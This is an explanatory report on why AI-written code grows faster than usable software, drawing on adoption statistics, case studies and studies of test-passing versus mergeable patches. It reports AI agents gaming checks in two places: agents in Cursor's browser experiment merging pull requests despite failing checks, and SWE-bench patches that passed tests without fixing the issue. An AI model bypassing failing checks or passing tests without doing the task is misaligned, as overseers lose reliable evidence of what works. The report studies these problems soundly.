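# Why AI-Generated Code Grows Faster Than Usable Software

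## How a code change reaches a user, and what AI has made cheaper

AI coding tools use large language models to write or edit code, working either from a request in plain language or from the code already on a developer's screen. Developers have adopted these tools quickly since 2022, and the amount of code they store has risen steeply, but the amount of software that people can use has grown more slowly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates from the records of more than 100,000 developers that the tools together raised the number of recorded code changes by 180% but the number of finished versions by only 30%.

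Usable software runs where people need it, does what they need, and keeps working because somebody maintains it. Code becomes usable software only after a series of further steps, most of which outsiders never see. An imaginary online shop that sells garden tools and employs a handful of developers can illustrate these steps.

### From the editor to the customer

Customers who want a refund currently email the shop, and an employee arranges it by hand. The shop wants a refund button on the order page instead. Someone records this as an issue, an entry in the project's task list, and the team decides that the button should return the full price, once, within thirty days of purchase.

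Ana, a developer, writes the code in the shop's *repository*, the stored collection of the project's source files and the history of every change to them. She works on a *branch*, a separate line of changes that leaves the main version alone. The refund button comes to about eighty lines in three files: one draws the button, one checks the date of the order, and one sends the refund request to the payment company. Each time a piece works on her own computer, she saves it as a *commit*, one recorded change to the repository with a short description. Commits take little effort to make and can be undone, and she makes four for the refund button.

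Then she opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that others can check before it is added to the main version. This starts the automated tests, small programs somebody had to write that run the new code and check that it does what it should. One of them places an order for £30, presses the button and checks that £30 comes back.

Ben, a colleague, does the *code review*, reading the proposed change and judging whether it should go in. An automated reviewer can do some of this too. Ben asks what happens if an impatient customer presses the button twice. No test covers that case, and the customer would get two refunds. Ana fixes the bug and adds a test, and Ben *merges* the pull request, accepting it into the main version of the code. The best-known counts of coding activity, commits and merged pull requests, cover the work only up to this point, before any customer has seen the button.

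Next, a computer builds the program by combining the source files with the outside code they depend on into something a server can run. Ana's team wrote the build instructions and has to keep them current. The shop's product manager decides when the result becomes a *release*, a packaged, numbered version of a program offered for use. The manager holds version 4.12 back for two days because nobody has written the help page on refunds. *Deployment* puts that version onto the machines where it will run. An operations engineer sends it to one server in ten, watches the error rate for an hour, and then sends it to the rest. The button is now in *production*, the live environment where a program serves real users.

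*Operation* starts at that moment and has no fixed end. It covers the work and computing that keep a deployed program running, including handling failures. When the payment company's service stops responding one Saturday night, forty refunds are left half-finished, and whoever is on call has to find out which customers got their money. *Maintenance* means changing existing code after its first release so that it stays correct, secure and compatible. A year later, the payment company changes the format in which it accepts requests, and a third of Ana's eighty lines need rewriting even though nobody at the shop wanted anything new.

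In the last stage, customers have to find the button, trust it and press it. If it sits in a menu that nobody opens, the employee will keep answering refund emails.

The industry calls this path the software development life cycle. *GitHub Universe*, a news report (Constantin, 2026), describes it as running from planning through coding and testing to release. Large companies go through the same stages with more tools and checks. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of the burden AI-generated code creates later, followed changes through review, tests, static analysis (a search for faults without running the code), deployment and the monitoring of live systems.

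### Three generations of coding tools

*Autocomplete*, which suggests code while a developer types, came first. GitHub, the dominant site for hosting repositories, launched the first widely adopted autocomplete tool, GitHub Copilot, in June 2022. When Ana types a comment such as "refund the order if it is under thirty days old", the tool suggests the next few lines, and she accepts them or keeps typing. She still decides where the code goes and assembles the change herself.

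*Interactive agents*, which arrived in early 2025, edit files and run code while a developer watches and directs them. Ana describes the button in a sentence or two. The agent finds the three files, edits them, runs the tests and reworks whatever fails, while she approves or corrects its work. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and Cursor are examples.

An *autonomous agent* takes a task, works alone and returns a finished pull request. GitHub introduced its own on May 19, 2025. Ana assigns it the refund issue as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and saves its commits to a draft pull request. When it finishes, Ana gets a notification and can review the work, ask for revisions or merge it. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can each work as either kind of agent, depending on how large a task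 the developer hands over and how closely she watches.

Demirer and colleagues call the two kinds "sync" and "async" agents and describe which outputs each generation affects. In their scheme, a tool augments a stage when it speeds up the person's own work there, and automates the stage when it produces the output itself. The automation is partial if a person still has to check the result.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agent | Autonomous agent |
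|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | augments | partly automates | partly or fully automates |
| Files | none | partly automates | partly or fully automates |
| Commits | none | augments | partly or fully automates |
| Pull requests | none | augments | partly or fully automates |
| Projects | none | none | none |
| Releases | none | none | none |

Autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code, while both kinds of agent help with the work up to the pull request. The autonomous agent can produce commits and pull requests itself, whereas the interactive one only speeds up the person who makes them. None of the three helps with the release. The scheme covers only these three kinds of tool, but companies sell others, such as AI reviewers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations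 rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review paid for the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution, but the practice clearly exists.

### How much code AI now writes

Published figures on AI's share of code are not directly comparable because they use different units (functions, commits, pull requests, lines) and different methods of detecting AI involvement.

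The best measurement for the autocomplete years comes from a study in the journal *Science*, described in Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. The researchers trained a model to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions in the programming language Python, from roughly 160,000 developers. In the United States, AI's share of newly written functions (self-contained pieces of a program) rose from about 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024.

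Agents are easier to spot because many sign their commits as co-authors. In the week of September 29, 2025, Claude Code accounted for 180,000 of the 27.7 million public commits on GitHub, or 0.7%. By the week of March 16, 2026, it accounted for 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%, according to AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026). The article put the share for all AI coding tools at roughly 5%. These percentages are minimums, because developers can remove the signature and autocomplete never leaves one.

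Newer numbers from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly count of activity on its site, are much larger. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests GitHub received in September 2026, up from 17% in March. That made 110 million agent-started pull requests in one month, about six times the March number. GitHub dates the surge to around June and mentions better models, more agent tools and wider use of cloud machines, without crediting any one of them. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the 40% covers only agents that GitHub can detect. The figure also refers only to first drafts and doesn't measure how much of each draft survives until the merge.

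Counts from outside GitHub are lower. Amplifying (2026), which runs a daily index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests as of December 1, 2026, and found an agent's public mark on 17.8% of them. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026 across a million critical open-source repositories. GitHub's activity totals generally include private repositories and these two counts do not, which may explain much of the gap. GitHub's share and AI World's both rose steeply over the months they cover.

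The total volume has grown along with the share. GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits in the year to September 30, 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. It recorded 7.38 billion in September alone, more than five times as many as the previous September. Merged pull requests reached 1.3 billion for the year, up from 402 million two years earlier.

The shares are higher still at the companies that build these models. Tran and colleagues found that AI-generated changes, including both autocomplete and agents, made up nearly 70% of Google's submitted code of known authorship by April 1, 2026. Three weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that figure and notes that nobody has measured the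 share for the whole industry.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the production codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share was in the low single digits in February 2025, when Claude Code launched. Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing put the figure at over 90% of internal code contributions in September, according to Amplifying (2026). Some of that increase may come from a difference in what was counted, since the news site The Decoder had already reported that the company's leaders put the share above 90% when they included scripts and experimental code.

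A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the filing, average daily code volume per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The first figure covers a typical engineer's merged code and the second is an average of all code volume, so together they do not show a fivefold jump within a few months. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells the tool in question. Even so, an eightfold rise in merged code is very large compared with the effect of any earlier programming aid.

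### The argument that code outruns usable software

None of these counts measures whether the code was useful to anyone, and the people who sell the tools know it. "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters," Jay Parikh, who runs Microsoft's CoreAI division, said at GitHub's conference in October 2026. The argument that code will grow faster than completed work has five premises.

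1. Writing is one stage among several. Between the first line of the refund button and the first refund come testing, review, merging, building, release, deployment and operation.
2. AI has cut the cost of writing far more than the cost of the other stages. An agent may draft in ten minutes what took Ana a day, while Ben's reading, the product manager's decision and the Saturday night take about as long as before.
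3. More code cannot replace the later work. If Ben can properly read five pull requests a day, then twenty drafts give the shop five that he has read and fifteen in a queue.
4. Code that a team keeps costs work for as long as the team keeps it. The refund button will need attention whenever the payment company, the law or the rest of the shop changes.
5. Use of software grows more slowly than its supply. Forty new buttons do not bring forty times as many customers, or give the existing ones more hours in the day.

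Therefore the volume of code grows faster than the amount of usable software.

An example shows how the first three premises fit together. Suppose a feature takes ten hours of the team's time, four for writing code and six for everything else. If writing the code takes no time, the feature still takes six hours. The team can then finish ten features in the time that six used to take, a gain of two thirds, even though it can generate as much code as it likes. Upkeep has a more gradual effect. Each finished feature needs a little of the team's time from then on, so the hours left for new features shrink as old ones accumulate, unless upkeep also takes less time. The premise about use applies at the end of the path, where a program may have passed every earlier stage and still be something nobody wants.

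The conclusion is about growth rates, so it can hold even if usable software increases greatly, as long as code increases more. It also depends on how costs compare at a given time. If AI made review, release and operation cheaper as fast as it has made writing code cheaper, the second premise would stop being true, even if it was true when the tools first spread.

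## What separates a running program from the source code in its repository

Source code is text, and it does something only when machines run it on real data. People still often estimate the amount of usable software by counting code, because code is easy to count. Four properties describe how far a piece of code has progressed from text to a running program.

| Property | It holds when | Where to look for evidence |
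|---|---|---|
| Stored | the repository contains the code | the repository |
| Builds | a computer can turn the code into something that runs | an attempted build |
| Runs in production | machines in the live environment carry out its instructions | logs from those machines |
| Relied on | a person or another program would be worse off if it stopped | users and dependent programs |

The garden shop has code stuck at each point. A half-finished loyalty scheme on a branch fails to build because it calls a function that Ben has since deleted. The gift-voucher code builds and goes out with every release, but customers can't trigger it because the shop switched vouchers off after Christmas. Another program runs every night and emails a sales summary to a manager who left in March, and nobody would notice if it stopped. The refund button has all four properties once customers have started to use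 it.

A program can also break without anyone editing its code. If the payment company closes the shop's account, the refund button stops working that day.

### What the source code leaves out

A new developer who copies the shop's whole repository onto her laptop has all the code for the refund button, but she can't refund anyone yet. First she has to build the program with the right versions of the outside code. The program also needs its configuration, the settings that differ from one installation to another, such as the address of the payment company's service. It needs the shop's database, which contains the orders to refund. Finally, it needs permissions: a database account that may read orders, and a secret key that proves to the payment company that a request comes from the shop. Careful teams keep such keys out of the repository, since anyone who copied the files would get the keys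 too.

Besides its source code, a program in production needs machines with enough capacity for its busiest periods and services run by other companies, such as payment and email. When one of those services fails, it also needs an engineer who knows which log to check.

Many teams keep their build instructions, server settings and deployment steps in files next to the code, and an AI agent can draft those files too. A running program may also depend on things an agent can't supply, such as customers' orders or a contract with a payment company.

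Deploying a code change can take very little human work once someone has built a system for it. Grubic, Clarke-Lauer and colleagues (2023) describe Conveyor, Meta's deployment tool. It manages more than 30,000 deployment pipelines, automated sequences that carry new versions to the servers, across millions of machines. Many of Meta's services run in containers, packages that bundle a program with the files it needs. 97% of the pipelines for these services run without any manual step, and 55% put every code change into production as soon as it passes the automated tests. This is possible only because engineers built Conveyor and maintain it.

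A new repository has no files that set up automated builds, tests or deployment until someone adds them. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) examined 335 vibe-coded repositories, projects whose makers had AI write most of the code from plain-language requests. Only 43.6% contained such files, compared with 91.9% of very popular projects. A project without them may still run, because its maker can deploy it by hand or through a hosting company. Popular projects have also usually had more time and more people to add these files.

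### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its systems made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

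The trouble began in Knight's order router, a program that breaks a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to the markets. The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. While Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter earlier in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

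In July 2012 the firm wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.

Knight copied the new code onto its eight servers in stages, starting on July 27. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When the scheme opened on August 1, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag still started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled and so kept sending more orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

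Someone who had read the new source code closely would have correctly predicted the behaviour of seven servers, but not the eighth. The failure there depended on which files that server held and how the code in them used a setting. Human oversight was also lacking. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts and employees generally did not read them. The router had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and Knight had no procedure for halting it when it malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC's announcement (2013).

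Power Peg had not run for nine years when a single setting started it again. Uber's *Introducing Piranha*, which presents a tool for deleting code behind outdated flags, warns that an error in the system that manages the flags can also make such code run unexpectedly. Stored code can therefore start or stop running without a new commit.

### The xz package and its extra line

At Knight, one machine had a different version from the others. With xz, a compression program common on Linux systems, the released package differed from the repository it supposedly came from.

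In early 2024, the developer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution, were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to a backdoor, a hidden way into a system, in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

1. Someone with the right to change the repository added two compressed files that looked like test data. They contained most of the malicious code. In version 5.6.0 no test even used them.
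2. The release package, the archive that Linux distributions download, had an extra line in one of its build scripts. The repository did not contain that line.
3. When a distribution built the package, the line launched a hidden script that checked its surroundings. It continued only on 64-bit Linux for Intel-type processors, with a particular compiler and linker, and only if the build was producing a Debian or RPM package, the two main package formats on Linux.
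4. If everything matched, the script unpacked the code from the "test" files and built it into liblzma, the library that other programs use for xz compression.
5. On affected machines the login server loaded that library, and the code redirected a function that checks a user's key. Freund had not yet worked out exactly what the code did there, but thought it likely to let an attacker in or run commands before any login.

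The xz repository and the release package with the same version number both contained the malicious code, stored in two odd files. Only the package had the extra line that added this code to the library during the build, so a distribution that built from the package would have had the backdoor, while a developer who built from the repository would not.

The login server, OpenSSH, does not use liblzma directly. Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH so that it can report to systemd, which manages a Linux machine's services, and a systemd library depends on liblzma. Reading OpenSSH's own repository would not have revealed that xz code would end up inside the running server. The two versions had reached few distributions, mostly pre-release ones, when Freund wrote.

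### How Google and Meta find code that nothing runs

Knight left one unused function in place for nine years. Google and Meta had so much dead code (code that nothing in live use needs) that each built a system to delete it. Even unused code takes up engineers' time. Their main difficulty was confirming that a piece of code was dead, which is often impossible from its text alone.

Google's Sensenmann system looks for unused code to delete, as Norman (2023) explains on Google's testing blog. It starts with the build system's record of which libraries go into which programs. A library that no program includes can be deleted. To find out whether anyone uses the programs themselves, Google logs every run of its internal programs. When one has not run for a long time, Sensenmann proposes deleting it along with any libraries that only it needed.

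Automated tests complicate this method because they keep running a library long after the last real program has stopped using it. If those runs counted as use, Sensenmann could delete only untested code, so it keeps or deletes each library together with its tests. In terms of the four properties, a library that only its tests use builds and runs every day, but not in production.

Meta's Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF) looks for dead code down to single functions and variables. Meta's *automating dead code cleanup* (2023) explains that SCARF combines a map of references in the source code with records of what happens on live systems. For example, a website's code might send any request for the address "/photos/" to a component that displays photos. The component appears to be in use in the source code because something refers to it. If the logs show that no such request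 ever arrives, SCARF can remove the reference and then the component.

Deleting live code by mistake is more dangerous than leaving dead code in place. Some programs build a function's name while they run, so live code may have no visible reference to it. SCARF therefore also searches for names as plain text and errs on the side of keeping code. Engineers catch some wrong deletions in review, but others have reached production.

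By April 2023, Sensenmann had removed nearly 5% of all C++ code at Google and was proposing more than 1,000 deletions a week. Meta's SCARF had removed more than 100 million lines in five years, through over 370,000 change requests. Meta's accounts differ on the period. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), a research paper on SCARF, gives 104 million lines "in the last year alone". Meta's *automating product deprecation* (2023) gives one year for the deleted data and five years for the deleted code, so the paper probably gives the data period for the code by mistake.

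Neither total measures the share of code that is unused. Sensenmann checks whether anyone runs a program at all, so a program that runs daily may still contain features that nobody has used in years. The 5% covers only the code Google had found and removed by that date.

### Inactive and personal repositories

No one clears out public repositories. Anyone can create one for homework, an experiment or a backup, then abandon it. Kalliamvakou and colleagues studied the risks of mining GitHub for data and found that raw repository measures are unreliable guides to a project's health. *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of scientific software projects that become inactive and later revive, summarizes their work as showing that such measures can misclassify both abandoned and active projects.

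A typical repository can be small. *Who Do You Think You Are?* (2025) covers 36,226 GitHub repositories of research software, and the most common kind has one developer and three commits, is 50 days old and is inactive. Of these repositories, 15,405 had one contributor and 4,911 had more than ten. Research software may well be written by one person more often than other software is, so these proportions may not hold for GitHub as a whole.

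Researchers who want to study serious projects have to screen out the rest, and what remains depends heavily on their criteria. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected repositories related to a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A search for "mcp-server" alone matched 76,249. To exclude toy projects, the researchers kept only repositories with at least three stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), three contributors or 50 commits. Requiring all three would have left only 3,703 repositories and excluded substantial projects with a single maintainer.

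A lack of recent commits is an even weaker sign that nobody uses the code. A May 2026 count on a personal blog, *abandoned repositories on github*, found that 95.3% of public Ruby repositories had received no commit for over a year. The blogger warns that much of this reflects the language's age, since Ruby projects have been accumulating since 1995. A repository can also stop receiving commits because its code is finished. The garden shop's routine for converting pounds to kilograms has not changed in six years, but it still runs with every delivery. Researchers usually have to choose a cut-off anyway. *Beyond the Grave* cites one study that treated a project as failed after a year without commits and another that used two years.

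### Scripts that run and are never stored

Useful code can also run without entering a repository. Suppose Ana has to complete the forty half-finished refunds from the Saturday outage. She asks an AI tool for a short script that compares the shop's orders with the payment company's records and completes any missing refunds. She reads the script, tries it on one order, runs it on the other thirty-nine and deletes the file. The script ran on live data and forty customers relied on it to get their money back, but no commit or pull request records that it existed.

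Code doesn't have to acquire all four properties, or acquire them in a fixed order. A script like Ana's skips storage, and in many languages it needs no separate build either. It also avoids most of the later work, because nobody will have to maintain it.

Large companies also write programs of this kind but may keep them. Norman lists "one-shot data migration programs", which move data from an old system to a new one, among the things Sensenmann clears out. Such a program is useful for only one run but stays in the repository for years. If its author had deleted it after that run, Google would have had the same benefit with less code.

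AI makes these scripts much easier to produce, and they probably account for some of the value of AI coding. They leave no public record, so their number is hard to estimate. Commit counts will therefore understate this part of the benefit, and they also overstate the growth of lasting software.

### What a count of repository code can show

A commit count is good evidence of whether coding activity is rising, as long as the counting method stays the same, and the recent increase at GitHub is far too large to be a measurement error. But the same count could come from a million new businesses or a million abandoned experiments. It rises even when software shrinks, because deleting code also takes a commit. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) reports that over 14% of changes at Meta are explicitly for improving existing code, which includes deleting dead code.

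Stars and commits are evidence of interest and effort, so they help exclude toy repositories, but they don't establish that anyone runs the program. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined about 12,800 projects created after August 2025, each with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. It found traces of coding agents in 72% of them, compared with 26% of older projects selected the same way. In 41% of the new projects, more than a fifth of the commits showed traces of agents. AI use is therefore not confined to toy repositories, though many of the new projects were themselves tools for AI agents.

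Researchers have to look beyond the repository to learn whether code runs. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) checked for live deployments of a set of AI-built projects, nearly all of them web applications with a median of 8,254 lines. It concluded that these applications were running systems that outsiders could reach and attack.

Reliance is easiest to observe for packages, because other programs declare which ones they depend on. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most depended-on packages in sixteen package registries. Developers had declared AI involvement in 2.93% of commits over the year to July 29, 2026. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July, still far below the 40% of pull requests that agents started on GitHub in September. This compares commits with pull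 requests in different months, and developers of critical packages may leave more of their AI use undeclared. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that AI's share is smaller in the code most other software depends on than in GitHub overall, although it is growing quickly in both.

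## Why code that passes its tests may still not be usable

A program can build and run but still do the wrong thing. People judge code by at least four standards, and how well it meets one is weak evidence of how well it meets the next.

| Standard | Question | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| It compiles | Can a computer translate the source code into a working program file? | a compiler, usually within minutes |
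| It passes its tests | Does it give the expected result in every case that somebody wrote down? | the automated tests, usually within minutes or hours |
| A maintainer would accept it | Would the person who looks after the project want to keep this code? | a reviewer, after reading it |
| It serves its users | Does it do what people need in the situations they meet? | the users, over weeks or years |

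Suppose the garden shop asks an agent to build the refund button. The code compiles and passes its tests. The button refunds £30 on a £30 order, refunds nothing on an order from last year, and does nothing when pressed a second time. Ben still rejects the code because the agent copied the code that contacts the payment company instead of calling the shop's existing function. The next time the payment company changes its format, someone would have to find and fix both copies. The agent removes the duplicate and Ben merges the change. A week later, a customer who has already received a £10 refund by email for a spade that arrived scratched presses the button and gets another £30. No test covered that case because nobody had written it down, and Ben hadn't thought of it.

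Code can also miss the third standard but meet the fourth. A commenter in *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, doubts that most of their AI-written changes would be merged into a large professional project, but on a one-person project merges everything automatically and deals with the problems later.

### What a test can check

Someone has to choose the situations to test and the expected result for each. The refund code could receive more combinations of price, date, payment method and earlier refunds than anyone could list, so the tests cover only a sample. When they pass, the team knows that the code handles the sample, but not whether it handles the other combinations.

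An agent can also write the tests, but if it has misunderstood the request, the code and the tests may share the same misunderstanding. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on coding agents, describes a study of the tests that agents wrote while working on benchmark tasks. The agents wrote tests about as often on the tasks they failed as on the ones they solved. Many of these tests displayed what the program did without checking it against an expected answer, and telling the agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change the outcome.

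Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, which makes them too strict for judging other solutions. A test that checks for the exact wording of an error message will fail a correct program that words the message differently. Bhati also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 benchmark tasks that a leading model did not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the task description for about six in ten of them.

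Tests rarely check some qualities of code that matter later, such as security. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions were about half as long and had about half as many branches. In Python and Java, automated analysers found more security problems in the AI versions, and more severe ones, but in C the human code had more of the severe problems. Code from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, triggered defect warnings on about two thirds of 600 tasks and security warnings on about a third. The researchers had chosen those tasks because they tend to cause trouble, and a warning can be as minor as an unused parameter, so these rates are much higher than the share of ordinary code that would fail a user.

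### What maintainers refused

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested the step from the second standard to the third. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. For each issue, an agent receives the repository from before a person fixed the problem and writes a patch (a set of edits). An automated grader then runs tests on the patch.

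For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub as they would ordinary pull requests. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. Because reviewers differ in taste, METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR scored each model relative to that rate. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

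Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the automated grader. METR also estimated how long a task would take a person if Claude 4.5 Sonnet had an even chance of completing it successfully. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough, since the benchmark's tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate.

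The maintainers refused patches for three main reasons: they did not properly fix the issue, they broke other code, or their quality was poor, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first reason means that some patches passed the tests without solving the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on quality than the Claude models.

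The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the faults, so the study does not show the limit of what these models could do. However, METR made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The human fixes for these issues also averaged only about 17 changed lines, and larger changes give an agent more chances to make mistakes.

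### What later models have changed

The newest model METR tested dated from September 2025. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the data and argued that the merge rate had stopped rising late in the period, though it conceded that nobody had measured newer models as carefully. A reply in *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the sample mixed flagship models with lesser ones and ended before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many developers considered clearly better. METR's own trend estimate depends on which models it includes, so five models are too few to show whether the merge rate has stopped rising.

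FrontierCode is a June 2026 benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Cognition asked maintainers of 36 open-source repositories to write the tasks and specify what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that violates any essential requirement gets zero, and the others earn credit for each further requirement they meet (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

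In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of multi-line warnings and printed the rest the old way. The text on the screen is identical, so a test that compares the output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, all but the first line of each multi-line warning will still go to the screen. The solution scored zero because the maintainer had made correct use of the function an essential requirement.

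By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this revised version of the benchmark gives no credit for runs that looked up the solution online, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Neither score is the percentage of patches a maintainer would merge, because solutions can earn partial credit. Still, the difference is large and suggests that newer models meet maintainers' requirements considerably more often than those METR studied, although even the best model missed almost half of the available credit.

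### How much agent-written code developers keep

Benchmarks leave out the developer who corrects an agent as it works. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of real sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool and agreed to make the logs public. The researchers replayed every edit the agent made and checked which of the agent's lines were in the developer's commit.

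In the first release of the data, from April 2026, 44.3% of the lines that agents wrote across about 6,000 sessions ended up in a commit. In the September release, which covered almost 18,000 sessions, 59.4% did. The agents probably improved between the two releases, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories rose from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

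In the September data, developers deleted about 30% of the agents' lines before committing, and the agents overwrote most of the other lost lines themselves. Not all of this is waste, since people also rewrite their own drafts. The true survival rate is probably lower than the measured one, because a session in which the developer abandoned everything leaves no commit and therefore no log. Deleted code seems to return in a different form only uncommonly. Of 100 deletions the researchers checked by hand, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

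A commit is weaker evidence that code is usable than a maintainer's approval, because the person who commits the code may hardly have read it. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% where both had written some. Yet commits from the nearly all-agent sessions introduced 0.47 security warnings per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. Baumann and colleagues note that developers may keep more because the code is better or because they check it less. The higher rate of security warnings makes the second explanation plausible, though across all the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their turns.

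### Cursor's web browser

On January 14, 2026, Cursor published Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which describes agents building a web browser called FastRender almost without human help. Planner agents divided the project into tasks, worker agents completed them, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents ran at once for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

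Later counts were higher. Cursor's chief operating officer told R&D World that the agents had produced 1.3 million lines in six days, and *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), by the code-quality firm Software Improvement Group, counted over 3 million in February. The exact cost is unknown, but the firm cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

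Two days after Cursor's announcement, a programmer who uses the name embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the programmer went back through 100 commits without finding one that compiled cleanly. Agents had merged recent pull requests even though the automated checks failed, and Cursor had published neither build instructions nor a version known to work. The million lines of code available to outsiders at that point did not meet the first standard.

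Cursor then added build instructions. Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that by January 19 the browser compiled and opened a window. Four days later, in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), the Cursor engineer who ran the project showed it loading pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but slow to appear. JavaScript, the language behind most interactive features of web pages, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing the code to support it.

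Lin said the commits were broken because Cursor had allowed small errors on purpose. Requiring every commit to compile would have made thousands of agents wait for one another, and other agents usually fixed the errors within a few commits. This makes sense for an experiment in coordinating agents, which is what Lin says the project was. The repository had nearly 30,000 commits, many of which nobody could have run. Lin later repeated in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor had not built the browser for outside use, and described the result as almost entirely runnable. Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that another Cursor engineer said he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

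Software Improvement Group gave the browser's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm has assessed. The firm estimates that a change would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. It sells such assessments. Its score measures how easy the code is to change, not how well the browser works.

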